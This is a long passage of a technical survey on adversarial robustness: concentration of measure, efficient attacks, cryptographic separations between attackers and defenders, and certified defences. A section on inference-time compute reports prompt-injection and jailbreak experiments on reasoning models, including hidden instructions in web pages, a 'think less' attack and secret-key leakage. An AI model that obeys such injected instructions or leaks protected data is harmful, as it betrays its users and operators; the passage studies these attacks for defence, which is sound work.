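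In the security game, an honest sampler draws and signs every input before the attacker sees it. But the signer of a document may be the attacker, as when a spammer writes a message designed to fool a filter and then signs it. The signature shows who sent the message, but not whether the filter labels it correctly.

Ordinary processing such as resizing or compression would also make the classifier reject many harmless images, because it invalidates their signatures. The processing software could sign its own output, but an attacker who controlled that software could sign altered images.

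## When efficient attackers find the weaknesses that exist

A signature protects a classifier by tying one part of the input to another, so an attacker who changes the message also needs a new signature that matches it. If an input's coordinates are independent, no part has to match another, and an efficient attacker can do almost as well as a computationally unbounded one.

### Most inputs are close to a mistake

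A product distribution draws every coordinate independently, as in a string of random bits. For any region of inputs with probability ε, such as the inputs a classifier gets wrong, let d(x) be the smallest number of coordinates that must change to move x into the region. Because the n coordinates are independent and changing one changes d(x) by at most one, McDiarmid's inequality implies that d(x) falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for being t or more above the average.

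Since d(x) is zero throughout the region, it equals zero with probability ε. Its average can then be at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2), or d(x) would reach zero less often than that. Allowing for deviations above the average, all but a fraction δ of inputs satisfy

d(x) ≤ √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ)).

With n = 10,000 coordinates and an error of 1 percent, the average distance to a mistake is at most 152 changes, and 99 percent of inputs are within about 300 changes, or 3 percent of the coordinates. With a million coordinates, 99 percent of inputs are within about 3,000 changes, or 0.3 percent of the coordinates.

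This effect, called concentration of measure, also occurs in many other high-dimensional spaces. A bound in *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) implies that about 99 percent of the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions lies within 0.03 of any region that covers half of it. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody concluded that no classifier with constant error can be robust on such a space, however it was trained.

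They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, under which a perfect classifier has no mistakes for an attacker to find. The constant-in-the-ball definition is stricter here, because the attacker only has to reach an input that the classifier gives the other label. If inputs have 10,000 independent coordinates and each label has probability 1/2, changing at most 210 coordinates is enough to reach the opposite label from at least 98 percent of inputs. Even the true function then has a robust error near one, so the task is in World 1 at a budget of 210 changes.

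### Steering an input into the error region

An attacker cannot tell from any of this which coordinates to change. A string of 10,000 bits has more than 10⁵⁸⁰ neighbours within 300 flips, and random guessing works badly. Suppose a classifier errs on strings with at least 5,116 ones, which make up about 1 percent of all strings. If an attacker starts from a string with 5,000 ones, flipping 300 random bits causes an error with probability below one in ten billion, although flipping 116 zeros to ones is enough.

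Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that a polynomial-time attacker can find suitable changes for any classifier with constant error on a product distribution. The attacker needs only to draw fresh inputs and to query the classifier and the true labels. To raise the error from μ to ρ, it changes on average at most

(2/μ) √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates.

The proof adapts an attack on coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send a message and a public rule turns the messages into a random bit. An attacker tries to force the bit to be 1 by replacing a few messages. If we treat coordinates as messages and let the bit be 1 when the classifier is wrong, forcing the bit is the same as finding an adversarial example.

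The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the probability that the input would end up in the error region if all later coordinates were drawn afresh. It estimates p by sampling many such completions. At each coordinate, it follows these rules for some small threshold τ:

1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, use the best value found.
2. Otherwise, if the actual value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
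3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

After the last coordinate, p is 1 if the input is in the error region and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate left alone moves p by less than τ and does not lower it on average, so together these coordinates typically shift p by at most about τ√n. If τ is well below μ/√n, this shift is too small to take p from μ down to 0, so p almost always ends at 1. Each replacement raises p by about τ, so about 1/τ replacements, or √n/μ, are enough.

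Earlier coin-tossing attacks could not be used directly. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz's attack corrupts about √n parties, but it takes exponential time, cannot always choose which way to push the bit, and must corrupt a party before seeing its message. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) had studied a stronger attacker, who reads each message before corrupting its sender, and proved that no one-round protocol withstands many more than √n of these corruptions. An attacker on a classifier can naturally read first because it already has the whole input. Reading first lets Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker always push towards a mistake.

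### Almost as good as an unbounded attacker

The 2019 guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With n = 10,000, the formula implies that raising the error from 1 to 99 percent could take 46,000 changes, which is more than the number of coordinates. The running-time bound also grows like n¹², which is 10⁴⁸ for this n.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, greatly reduced the number of changes an attacker needs by measuring progress in ratios. Suppose an input has three random bits and the classifier errs only on 111, so the probability of error, p, starts at 0.125. If the first bit is 0, p drops to zero. An attacker who ignores drops smaller than τ = 0.2 would keep that bit and could no longer succeed. An attacker who looks at ratios sees a 100% drop and replaces the bit.

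The new rule replaces a coordinate when doing so gains at least λ in ln p. In the idealised version, where the attacker knows p exactly, p never reaches zero and the attack always succeeds. The randomness of each coordinate left alone costs at most λ²/2 on average. Since ln p rises from ln ε to 0, the average number of changes K satisfies

λK ≤ ln(1/ε) + nλ²/2.

The best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)), exactly twice the bound on the average distance to a mistake. An attacker who has to estimate p by sampling gives up when p becomes too small to estimate, but Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. For n = 10,000 and a success rate of 99 percent, the bounds on the average number of changes are:

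| Ordinary error | Nearest mistake | 2019 attack, additive rule | 2019 attack, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107 | 4,600 | 215 |
| 1% | 152 | more than n | 303 |
| 0.01% | 215 | more than n | 429 |

The last row matters because a good learner's error usually shrinks as it gets more data. The additive rule gives no useful bound once the error falls to about 1/√n, but the ratio rule works for any error of at least one over a polynomial in n.

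An efficient attack of this generality has to query inputs far from the original. If an attacker queried only inputs within the budget, the first mistake found would end the search, so the attacker could plan every query in advance by assuming each answer would be "no mistake". Etesami and colleagues proved that polynomially many queries planned in advance are not enough, even when the error region is one side of an unknown linear boundary. Their attack avoids this limit because its random completions can differ from the original input in a large share of the coordinates.

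### Other distributions and distances

Etesami and colleagues extended the attack to other spaces by translating an input into a string of bits, attacking the string and translating the result back. A Gaussian coordinate, for instance, corresponds to the number of ones among many random bits. This gives a nearly optimal attack on Gaussian inputs when the budget limits the sum of the changes.

The earlier result was weaker for Euclidean distance. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of Gaussian inputs and each coordinate has variance one, then 99 percent of inputs lie within about 4.7 of a mistake, whatever the dimension n. That is a small change in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical input has length 100. But the efficient attack was only guaranteed to find a mistake within a distance that grew like n^(1/4), with extra logarithmic factors. *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and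 Applications for Product Spaces* (2025) removed this dependence on the dimension.

Efficient attacks can exist even when the coordinates are not independent. The coordinates of a random point on a sphere depend on one another because their squares must add up to a fixed number, yet Etesami and colleagues derived an efficient attack for the sphere from the one for the Gaussian distribution.

They also extended the ratio rule to arbitrary sequences of dependent coordinates, but this version assumes that later coordinates respond to earlier changes. That assumption fits a coin-tossing protocol in which parties speak in turn, but not an attack on a finished photograph, where changing one pixel doesn't change the others.

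### When a bounded attacker is weaker

The original theorem assumes independent coordinates, Hamming distance and a constant error. Later work relaxed the constant error to any non-negligible error. Dropping any of these conditions can make the conclusion false.

If the coordinates of an input are not independent, the nearest misclassified input may be many changes away. For example, if an input consists of 10,000 copies of one fair coin flip, half of the inputs are all zeros and half are all ones. A classifier that errs only on the all-ones string and strings close to it has an error of 1/2, but an attacker must change thousands of bits of the all-zeros string to make the classifier err.

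The choice of distance matters even for independent coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1 percent of the time. Under the maximum norm, an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 0.1 raises the error only to 1.3 percent. Under Hamming distance, an attacker who may replace just one coordinate can cause an error on every input. Garg and colleagues point out that the 2019 attack left the maximum norm case open.

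When a classifier's error is negligible, nearby mistakes can exist but be infeasible to find. For example, suppose a classifier of random 10,000-bit strings errs only on those that a cryptographic hash function maps to 200 zeros. If the hash behaves like a random function, almost every string has such a mistake within 20 flips, because it has more than 2²⁰⁰ neighbours at that distance. Finding one would take about 2²⁰⁰ attempts, which is possible for an unbounded attacker but not an efficient one. This exception is narrow, because a learner with polynomially many examples usually has an error large enough for the ratio rule to work.

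Garg and colleagues' signature constructions use Hamming distance, so their choice of distance does not rule out the attack. Their first construction can also have a constant error, and it escapes the attack only because its coordinates are dependent. An attacker that changed the message and resampled everything after it would get a valid new key and signature, but the new key's codeword would differ from the old one in far more places than the budget allows. If the attacker kept the old key, it would have to forge a signature. The construction that always answers escapes both because its coordinates are dependent and because its classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

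Letting the classifier reject suspicious inputs does not help when coordinates are independent. If the classifier accepts and mislabels a constant fraction of inputs, the attacker can aim for those inputs.

### How far natural data meet the conditions

Real classifiers usually meet the condition on error, since an error of 1 percent or even 0.01 percent is large enough. Photographs fail the condition on independence, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The usual budget for images also limits how much each pixel can change, rather than the number of pixels changed. Etesami and colleagues accept that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

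Natural data could still be concentrated for other reasons. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the existence argument to attacks that aim for a chosen class, for data in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. About 99 percent of the cube's volume lies within Euclidean distance 1.2 of any region that fills half of it, while two random points in 10,000 dimensions are about 41 apart. But the extension assumes that the density of each class stays bounded as the dimension grows, which is a strong assumption for photographs. If the earlier pixels in a 10,000-pixel image confined each new pixel to half of its range, the density would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times that of uniform data. The cube's concentration bound would then give no guarantee below a distance of 47, which is more than the distance between two random points.

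Researchers have also tried to measure concentration directly, and *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys these attempts. One approach is to look for a region that holds a given share of the images but has few other images close by. If such a region exists, a classifier could in principle confine its mistakes to it and remain robust elsewhere. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched for these regions on standard image datasets and concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability there. This doesn't show that any learner can confine its mistakes to such a region.

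Concentration might also come from the process that generates the data. Fawzi and colleagues model images as a smooth function of Gaussian noise. Small changes to the noise make small changes to the image, so an attacker could run the efficient Gaussian attack on the noise. But to attack a given image, it would first have to recover the noise that produced it. Both steps can fail in the signature task. Its sampler also starts from independent random bits, but changing one bit can change much of the encoded key, and recovering the bits from a finished input would reveal the signing key.

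Dependence between pixels does not by itself protect a classifier the way a signature does. An ordinary image classifier does not check whether the pixels fit together, so it still gives a label when an attacker disturbs the usual relations between them. Attacks on images can also use information that the general theorem does not, such as the network's gradients. They can therefore do nearly as well as an unbounded attacker even where no concentration theorem applies, as they did on Marro and Lombardi's small networks.

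## Attackers and defenders with comparable computing power

The results on bounded attackers so far count every polynomial running time as efficient, so they do not distinguish between the computing power of two parties that both run in polynomial time. For example, an attacker that takes n³ steps might defeat every defence that takes n² steps to build but fail against one that takes n⁶. Recent work therefore gives each party an explicit size S, the number of gates in a circuit that does its computation. Size matches running time up to logarithmic factors.

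### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, let the attacker send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. The inputs must look natural, meaning that no defender of a given size can tell them from ordinary data. Without this condition, an attacker could win with bizarre inputs that nobody can label. If ε is the error a learner can reach on ordinary data, there are three possible schemes:

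- A transferable attack sends natural-looking inputs on which every defender of a given size has an error above 2ε. The attacker sees no model, so the same procedure must work against all of them.
- An adversarial defence publishes a classifier with error at most ε and flags suspicious batches of inputs, but rarely natural ones. Every attacker of a given size, even one with the classifier's full description, must either trigger the flag or leave the error at 7ε or below.
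- A watermark helps the owner of a classifier recognise copies. The owner publishes an accurate classifier and keeps a secret set of natural-looking inputs. Anyone who has the classifier but much less computing power than the owner has an error above 2ε on these inputs. Someone who trains a separate classifier with as much computing power as the owner can stay at or below 2ε.

Suppose circuits of size S can learn a classification task to error ε. Głuch and colleagues proved that the task then has at least one of three schemes, namely a transferable attack, a defence or a watermark. The attack has size S and works against defenders of size S. The defence and the watermark have size about S and withstand opponents whose size grows more slowly than √S / log S.

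### A task with a defence and a task with an attack

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) describes a simple task that can be defended. Inputs are random numbers, and the label is 1 if the number reaches an unknown threshold. The defender keeps its training examples and flags any number between the largest example with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. The classifier is always right outside this gap. With 1,000 examples, the gap contains about 0.2 percent of natural inputs on average. An attacker that causes errors on 10 percent of its inputs must put at least 10 percent of them in the gap, however much computing power it has. Głuch and colleagues proved more generally that tasks with bounded VC dimension have defences against unbounded attackers.

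Public-key encryption gives a learning task with a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a public key, a random bit and an encryption of that bit, and its true label is the encrypted bit. Ordinary learning is trivial because the label also appears unencrypted. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an independent random bit in the unencrypted position. It knows the true label because it did the encryption, but an efficient defender can only guess. The defender also can't detect whether the two bits differ, since that would break the encryption. In the signature constructions, by contrast, anyone can check whether the parts of an input belong together.

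Głuch and colleagues' own example gives the attacker less computing power than the defenders. Inputs are points on a circle, and an unknown line through the centre separates the labels. Half of the examples come encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker learns the line to within error ε from about 1/ε examples, then encrypts a random point near its estimate. Defenders of size up to order 1/ε² have an error of at least about 10ε² on natural inputs but about 5ε on the attacker's. For ε = 1 percent, these errors are 0.1 and 5 percent. The defender must return an encrypted label, and one label has many valid encryptions, so this isn't a classification task. The public-key example is a classification task and needs a weaker assumption.

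A transferable attack requires some computational hardness when the attacker is no larger than the defenders. Głuch and colleagues proved that this attack yields two distributions that are easy to sample and far apart, yet that the defenders cannot distinguish. Pairs like these can normally be used to build pseudorandom generators, but the standard construction does not apply here because sampling requires access to the task's examples.

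### From three options to two

A watermark's secret inputs look natural and cause errors for every small party, including those that ignore the published classifier. They are therefore already a transferable attack against small defenders. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss used this observation to drop the watermark and then proved a stronger result directly. If circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a classification task, at least one of these exists:

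- a transferable attack of size about S against every defender of size up to √S / log S;
- a defence of size about S against every attacker of size up to 3√S/(4 log S).

Their defence has an easier job than the one in the 2024 theorem. For each attacker, either the classifier's error must stay low or the flag rate must differ from the rate on natural inputs. They compare their constants with those of the earlier argument at two settings, with differences between flag rates in percentage points:

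| Result | Attack: defenders' error at least | Attack: flag rates differ by less than | Defence: error below | Defence: or flag rates differ by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Głuch and colleagues | 21% | 58 | 92% | 0.05 |
| Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss | 21% | 2 | 54% | 0.1 |
| Głuch and colleagues | 10% | 80 | 44% | 0.0005 |
| Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss | 10% | 1 | 25% | 0.005 |

In the earlier argument, improving the attack's guarantee always weakens the defence's guarantee. An attack is poorly hidden if its flag rate can differ by 58 percentage points, and a defence that allows 92 percent error on a two-way choice is worse than random guessing.

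The newer constants improve as the task becomes easier to learn. For any ε below 4 percent, the attack causes an error of at least 10ε while shifting flag rates by less than ε. The defence keeps the error below 25ε or shifts flag rates by at least ε²/2. Even at ε = 1 percent, the value in the last row, the defence may be hard to use. If it flags about half of all inputs, detecting a shift of 0.005 percentage points takes on the order of 100 million inputs.

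### The game behind the quadratic gap

The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders of some size s. The attacker sends an input, and the defender answers with a label and a flag. The defender's score is a weighted sum of the probability that its label is right and how much more often it flags the attacker's inputs than natural ones. Both sides may choose their circuits at random. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value, which is an average score that the defender can guarantee and that the attacker can prevent it from exceeding.

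An optimal random choice might involve exponentially many circuits. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that an even mixture of about log N circuits is nearly as good, where N is the number of opposing circuits. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, so about s log s are enough. A single circuit that plays the mixture has to contain all of them, which takes at least s² log s gates, so the winner is roughly quadratically larger than the opponents it beats. With s = 1,000 and constants ignored, the mixture has about 10,000 circuits and the single circuit has about 10 million gates.

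If the value is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both terms small against every small defender, which makes it a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender has a good mixture but still needs to publish a classifier, so it publishes an ordinary learned classifier f and tosses a private coin. It flags an input on heads if the mixture does, and on tails if the mixture's label differs from f's.

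Suppose an attack makes f err often without changing how often the mixture flags inputs. The mixture must then label many of the attacked inputs correctly, so it often disagrees with f. On natural inputs, both are usually right, so they rarely disagree. The flag rates therefore differ.

The learnability condition is necessary for this proof because the attacker sees f. The game includes only attackers that see no model, but such an attacker can train f and then attack it. If training takes few enough gates, the circuit that does both still has size s, and the mixture already handles it. The defender therefore uses its larger size to detect attacks, while learning f takes only about √S gates.

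Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that T² steps are enough to defend against an attacker that takes T steps, whenever a defence exists. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an attack of 10¹² operations takes a millisecond, while a defence that squares that number takes about 32 years. They also suggest that if a procedure with T² steps fails, this is evidence for a transferable attack. The evidence is weak because the proof shows only that a suitable circuit exists, and finding it could mean searching through exponentially many circuits.

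### When an input has many valid answers

The coin-toss defence works because two different labels cannot both be right. In a generative task, such as writing a summary, two answers can differ and both be valid, so disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence, at a gap slightly below quadratic.

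The task starts from a long computation in which every step needs the result of the previous one. An input of level ℓ contains the state after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is the state after at least ℓ + √ℓ steps, with its own proof. A natural input has level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so high levels almost never occur. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

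A defender who trains for S steps can run the computation to about level S and publish a model that answers with stored states. On natural inputs, this model is almost never wrong. But an attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new inputs. Each valid answer raises the level, so about 2√S rounds, or two million for S = 10¹², would take the attacker past level S. The model fails at some point because training did not reach far beyond that level. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure so that it looks like any other encrypted input.

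The model might handle encrypted inputs better than readable ones, so the attacker has to test it on encrypted ones. Each encrypted example therefore comes with a spare decryption key, which lets the attacker encrypt its own tests and read the answers. To match natural data, the attacker sends a readable natural input half the time. The attack still causes an error of at least about 25 percent.

### Computing after the input arrives

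A defender that can compute after seeing the input avoids this attack. It continues the computation from the state in the input for √ℓ more steps, under encryption if necessary. An attacker of size S cannot produce a valid input far above level S, so about √S steps, or a million in the example, are enough to make the defender's error negligible. By contrast, for every published model, some attacker no larger than S fools it.

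This later computation is a defender that no attack of size S can fool, so it rules out a transferable attack. The exact exponent is slightly above 1/2 because the hardness assumption allows some parallel speed-up.

The published model must also take far fewer than √S steps to evaluate. Without this limit, the defender could publish the later computation as its model, and the separation would disappear. The result therefore compares a fixed model that takes few steps to evaluate with a procedure that takes more, as well as computation before the attack with computation after it.

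Another of their tasks has no such limit, because the scarce resource is examples instead of time. Every readable example contains a digital signature, and an input at level ℓ proves, without revealing any signatures, that its maker holds ℓ distinct ones. A valid answer must prove possession of ℓ + √ℓ signatures. Suppose the defender trains on a million examples and the attacker sees at most 250,000. The defender keeps 250,000 signatures from training. After the input arrives, it draws 4,000 fresh examples and takes 500 more signatures from them, which a published model cannot contain because they are collected later. The defender can then answer every valid input up to level 250,000.

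Both tasks rely on strong cryptographic assumptions, including identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which a public name serves as the encryption key. The running-time task also relies on non-parallelizing languages, which are problems that parallel computing cannot speed up much, and incrementally verifiable computation, which updates a short proof after every step. The signature task relies on unforgeable signatures and publicly verifiable zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge (zk-SNARKs), which are short proofs that someone holds certain data.

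No comparable separation exists for classification, because the defender can run the later computation inside its flagging rule and flag an input when the result differs from the published classifier's label. It is still unknown whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, and whether some classification task has neither when the gap is smaller.

### Experiments with longer reasoning

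Reasoning language models also compute after seeing the input, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini could reason, without adversarially training them on the tested tasks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

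The attacks included long lists of examples with the attacker's preferred answer, and attempts by another language model, which had up to 25 tries. More attacker effort raised the success rate. But in the arithmetic tests with lists of examples, the success rate at any fixed level of attacker effort fell towards zero as the defending model reasoned longer. It also fell to zero in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

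Forty human testers, who didn't know the reasoning level, also attacked o1-preview. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with 15.6 to 16.8 at the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at a different level succeeded 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues also report several exceptions. Longer reasoning gave little protection when the attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Attackers who could directly optimise the model's internal representation of their text succeeded almost every time if the text was long enough. A "think less" attack got models, especially o1-mini, to cut their reasoning short. At a given setting, attacks were often more successful when the model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had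 got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. They cut reasoning off at the limit or added "Wait" to prolong it. With more reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 percent of injected instructions to about 75 percent, and from protecting a secret key in 60 percent of cases to 80 percent. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

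The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning itself. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something harmful. If the risk per token is one in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 percent after 100 tokens and about 80 percent after 16,000. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key leaks if it appears anywhere in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction that the model only discusses may do no harm.

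Images have been harder to defend. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that, on pictures altered to fool Google's Bard, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate against a version of o1 only from 46 to 39 percent. They propose that extra computation helps more when training has already made the model robust to similar inputs. To test this, they put misleading text in an image, optimised the pixels to make the model repeat it, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the target text is less likely. They then added a prompt telling the model to ignore text in the image.

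| Model | Adversarial training | Loss after 300 steps, plain prompt | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Only the most robust model clearly benefited. Each figure averages only two runs, and the test changes the instruction more than the amount of reasoning. A more direct test used a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, on the Bard images. Longer reasoning helped this model little at first, but the gain was significant after McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder.

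### What the theorem explains about these results

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss call their separation formal evidence that inference-time computation can improve robustness. It proves that such an improvement is possible, but through a different mechanism from the one in the experiments. In their running-time task, the defender needs more steps because a valid answer has to extend the attacker's computation. In the experiments, adding two small numbers takes almost no computation, and longer reasoning seems to help the model work out which text to ignore.

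The arithmetic and image tasks also have only one correct answer, so the separation for generative tasks does not apply to them. The theorem does not account for the exceptions either. Its defender runs a fixed program that no input can make stop early, the task defines exactly which answers are valid, and only the final answer counts, so visible reasoning cannot leak anything.

McDonald and colleagues' finding that the benefit depends on earlier training fits the theory even less well, because in the running-time task the later computation never uses the trained model. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss leave open whether there is a task in which a robust defender must reuse what it learned in training. They also cite 2022 tests by Croce and colleagues of image defences that compute after seeing the input. None of these defences did better than a fixed model against attacks adapted to them, and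 all needed more computation to run.

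## What a guarantee against bounded attackers can promise

A developer can promise that no harmful alteration exists within some distance of an input, or only that no attacker with stated resources can find one. The first promise holds even against unbounded attackers, but it needs a proof about the model. The second can hold even when harmful alterations exist, as in the signature constructions, but the developer must describe the attacker exactly and usually rely on an unproved assumption.

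### Proving that no harmful alteration exists

A certificate for an input is a radius within which the classifier provably gives the same answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves stability, not correctness, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a large certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certificate at least as large as a given radius.

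Exact verification searches for the worst allowed alteration. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once we fix which of these each neuron does, the network is linear and a linear program can find the worst alteration. But if 50 neurons could do either, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Verifiers first try cheaper bounds. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever

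1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is positive, and the attacker can choose any x between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the expression is at least −0.8, which settles nothing. If we split the problem at x = 0, one of the neurons is zero on each side. The expression is then at least 0.2, which proves robustness. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop and answer "unknown".

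Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Soltanalian (2026) gives a compact version of the argument in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. A network can use four neurons per clause to encode a logical formula, so that each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than their rounded versions. For a formula with 300 clauses, proving that the output stays below 100 therefore means proving that no assignment satisfies every clause.

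Such networks might depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and proves that the problem stays hard, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised algorithms. The proof uses formulas with m clauses where either some assignment satisfies every clause or no assignment satisfies more than nine in ten. The maximum output is at least m/60 above a threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other, and the noise typically moves it by less than m/100. The theorem applies to worst-case networks and doesn't establish how hard the problem is for typical trained networks.

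In practice, verifiers work under time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that allowed at most six hours for each set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can be valid on one implementation and not on another. A proof about the idealised network therefore holds for the deployed one only if rounding cannot change the answer.

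### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with certificates. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the winning answer has probability p under this noise. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a linear boundary perpendicular to the shift, where the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. The winner keeps its majority as long as r is below

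R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from the votes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, and allows each input's certificate a probability of up to 0.001 of being wrong. If 9,900 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.55. If all of them agree, it is about 0.80, the largest radius these settings can certify. Using 100,000 copies would raise that maximum only to about 0.95, and raising it to 1.6 would take about 90 billion copies. More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify.

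Stronger base classifiers require more computation for each vote. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one method, which removes the noise with an image generator before classifying, took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet picture. Their model removes the noise and classifies in one step. It certified more images than an earlier generator-based method at every radius they tested, with about 1/85 of the computation on average.

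Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid sampling. Their scores never change by more than a known multiple of the change in the input. If that multiple is 1 and the top score leads the next by 0.4, no change of Euclidean length below 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, can alter the answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to as many as two billion weights in *LipNeXt*, with these results:

| Data | Euclidean radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
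|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Simpler images allow larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies 92.0 percent of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.25.

These figures are not comparable with the 74 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, because their attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A radius of 0.14 covers a change of only about 0.65 to every value.

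The hardness results in earlier sections also limit certificates, because certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. In the pseudorandom function task, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that is robust on noticeably more than half of the inputs, so no more than that can be certified. For a classifier that depends on signatures, a correct verifier would report that harmful alterations exist even though no efficient attacker can find them, so only a guarantee against bounded attackers can count the classifier as robust.

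### Describing the attacker

A guarantee against bounded attackers has to specify the perturbation set, the attacker's access to the model, the number of queries, the running time, the hardness assumption and the probability of failure. Leaving one out can make the guarantee meaningless. For example, a limit of 1,000 queries gives little protection if the attacker has the model's weights and can run their own copy.

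A limit on access has to specify when the attacker chooses its queries, since one that must choose them all in advance is weaker than one that can react to each answer. A limit on running time has to include preparation, since an attacker might spend a year finding one alteration that works on every input. The limit may also depend on the defender's resources. For instance, the defences of Gluch and colleagues cover only attackers roughly quadratically smaller than the defender.

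### From an asymptotic statement to a number of operations

Asymptotic theorems don't give the numbers needed to make such a promise. For example, the bound for Garg and colleagues' signature-based classifier is its ordinary error α plus a negligible amount, but the theorem doesn't specify how small that amount is for a given key length.

To get a number, take Lamport's signature scheme with 128-bit secret strings and a 256-bit hash of each message. The verification key contains 512 values of a one-way function f, and a forger has to invert f on one of them or break the hash. Suppose the hash is secure and nobody can invert f faster than by trying all 2¹²⁸ strings. An attacker who evaluates f 10¹⁸ times a second makes about 3 × 10²⁵ attempts in a year. The security proof has to guess which of the 512 values the forger will invert, so the bound on the attacker's chance of success grows by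 that factor:

512 × (3.2 × 10²⁵) / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

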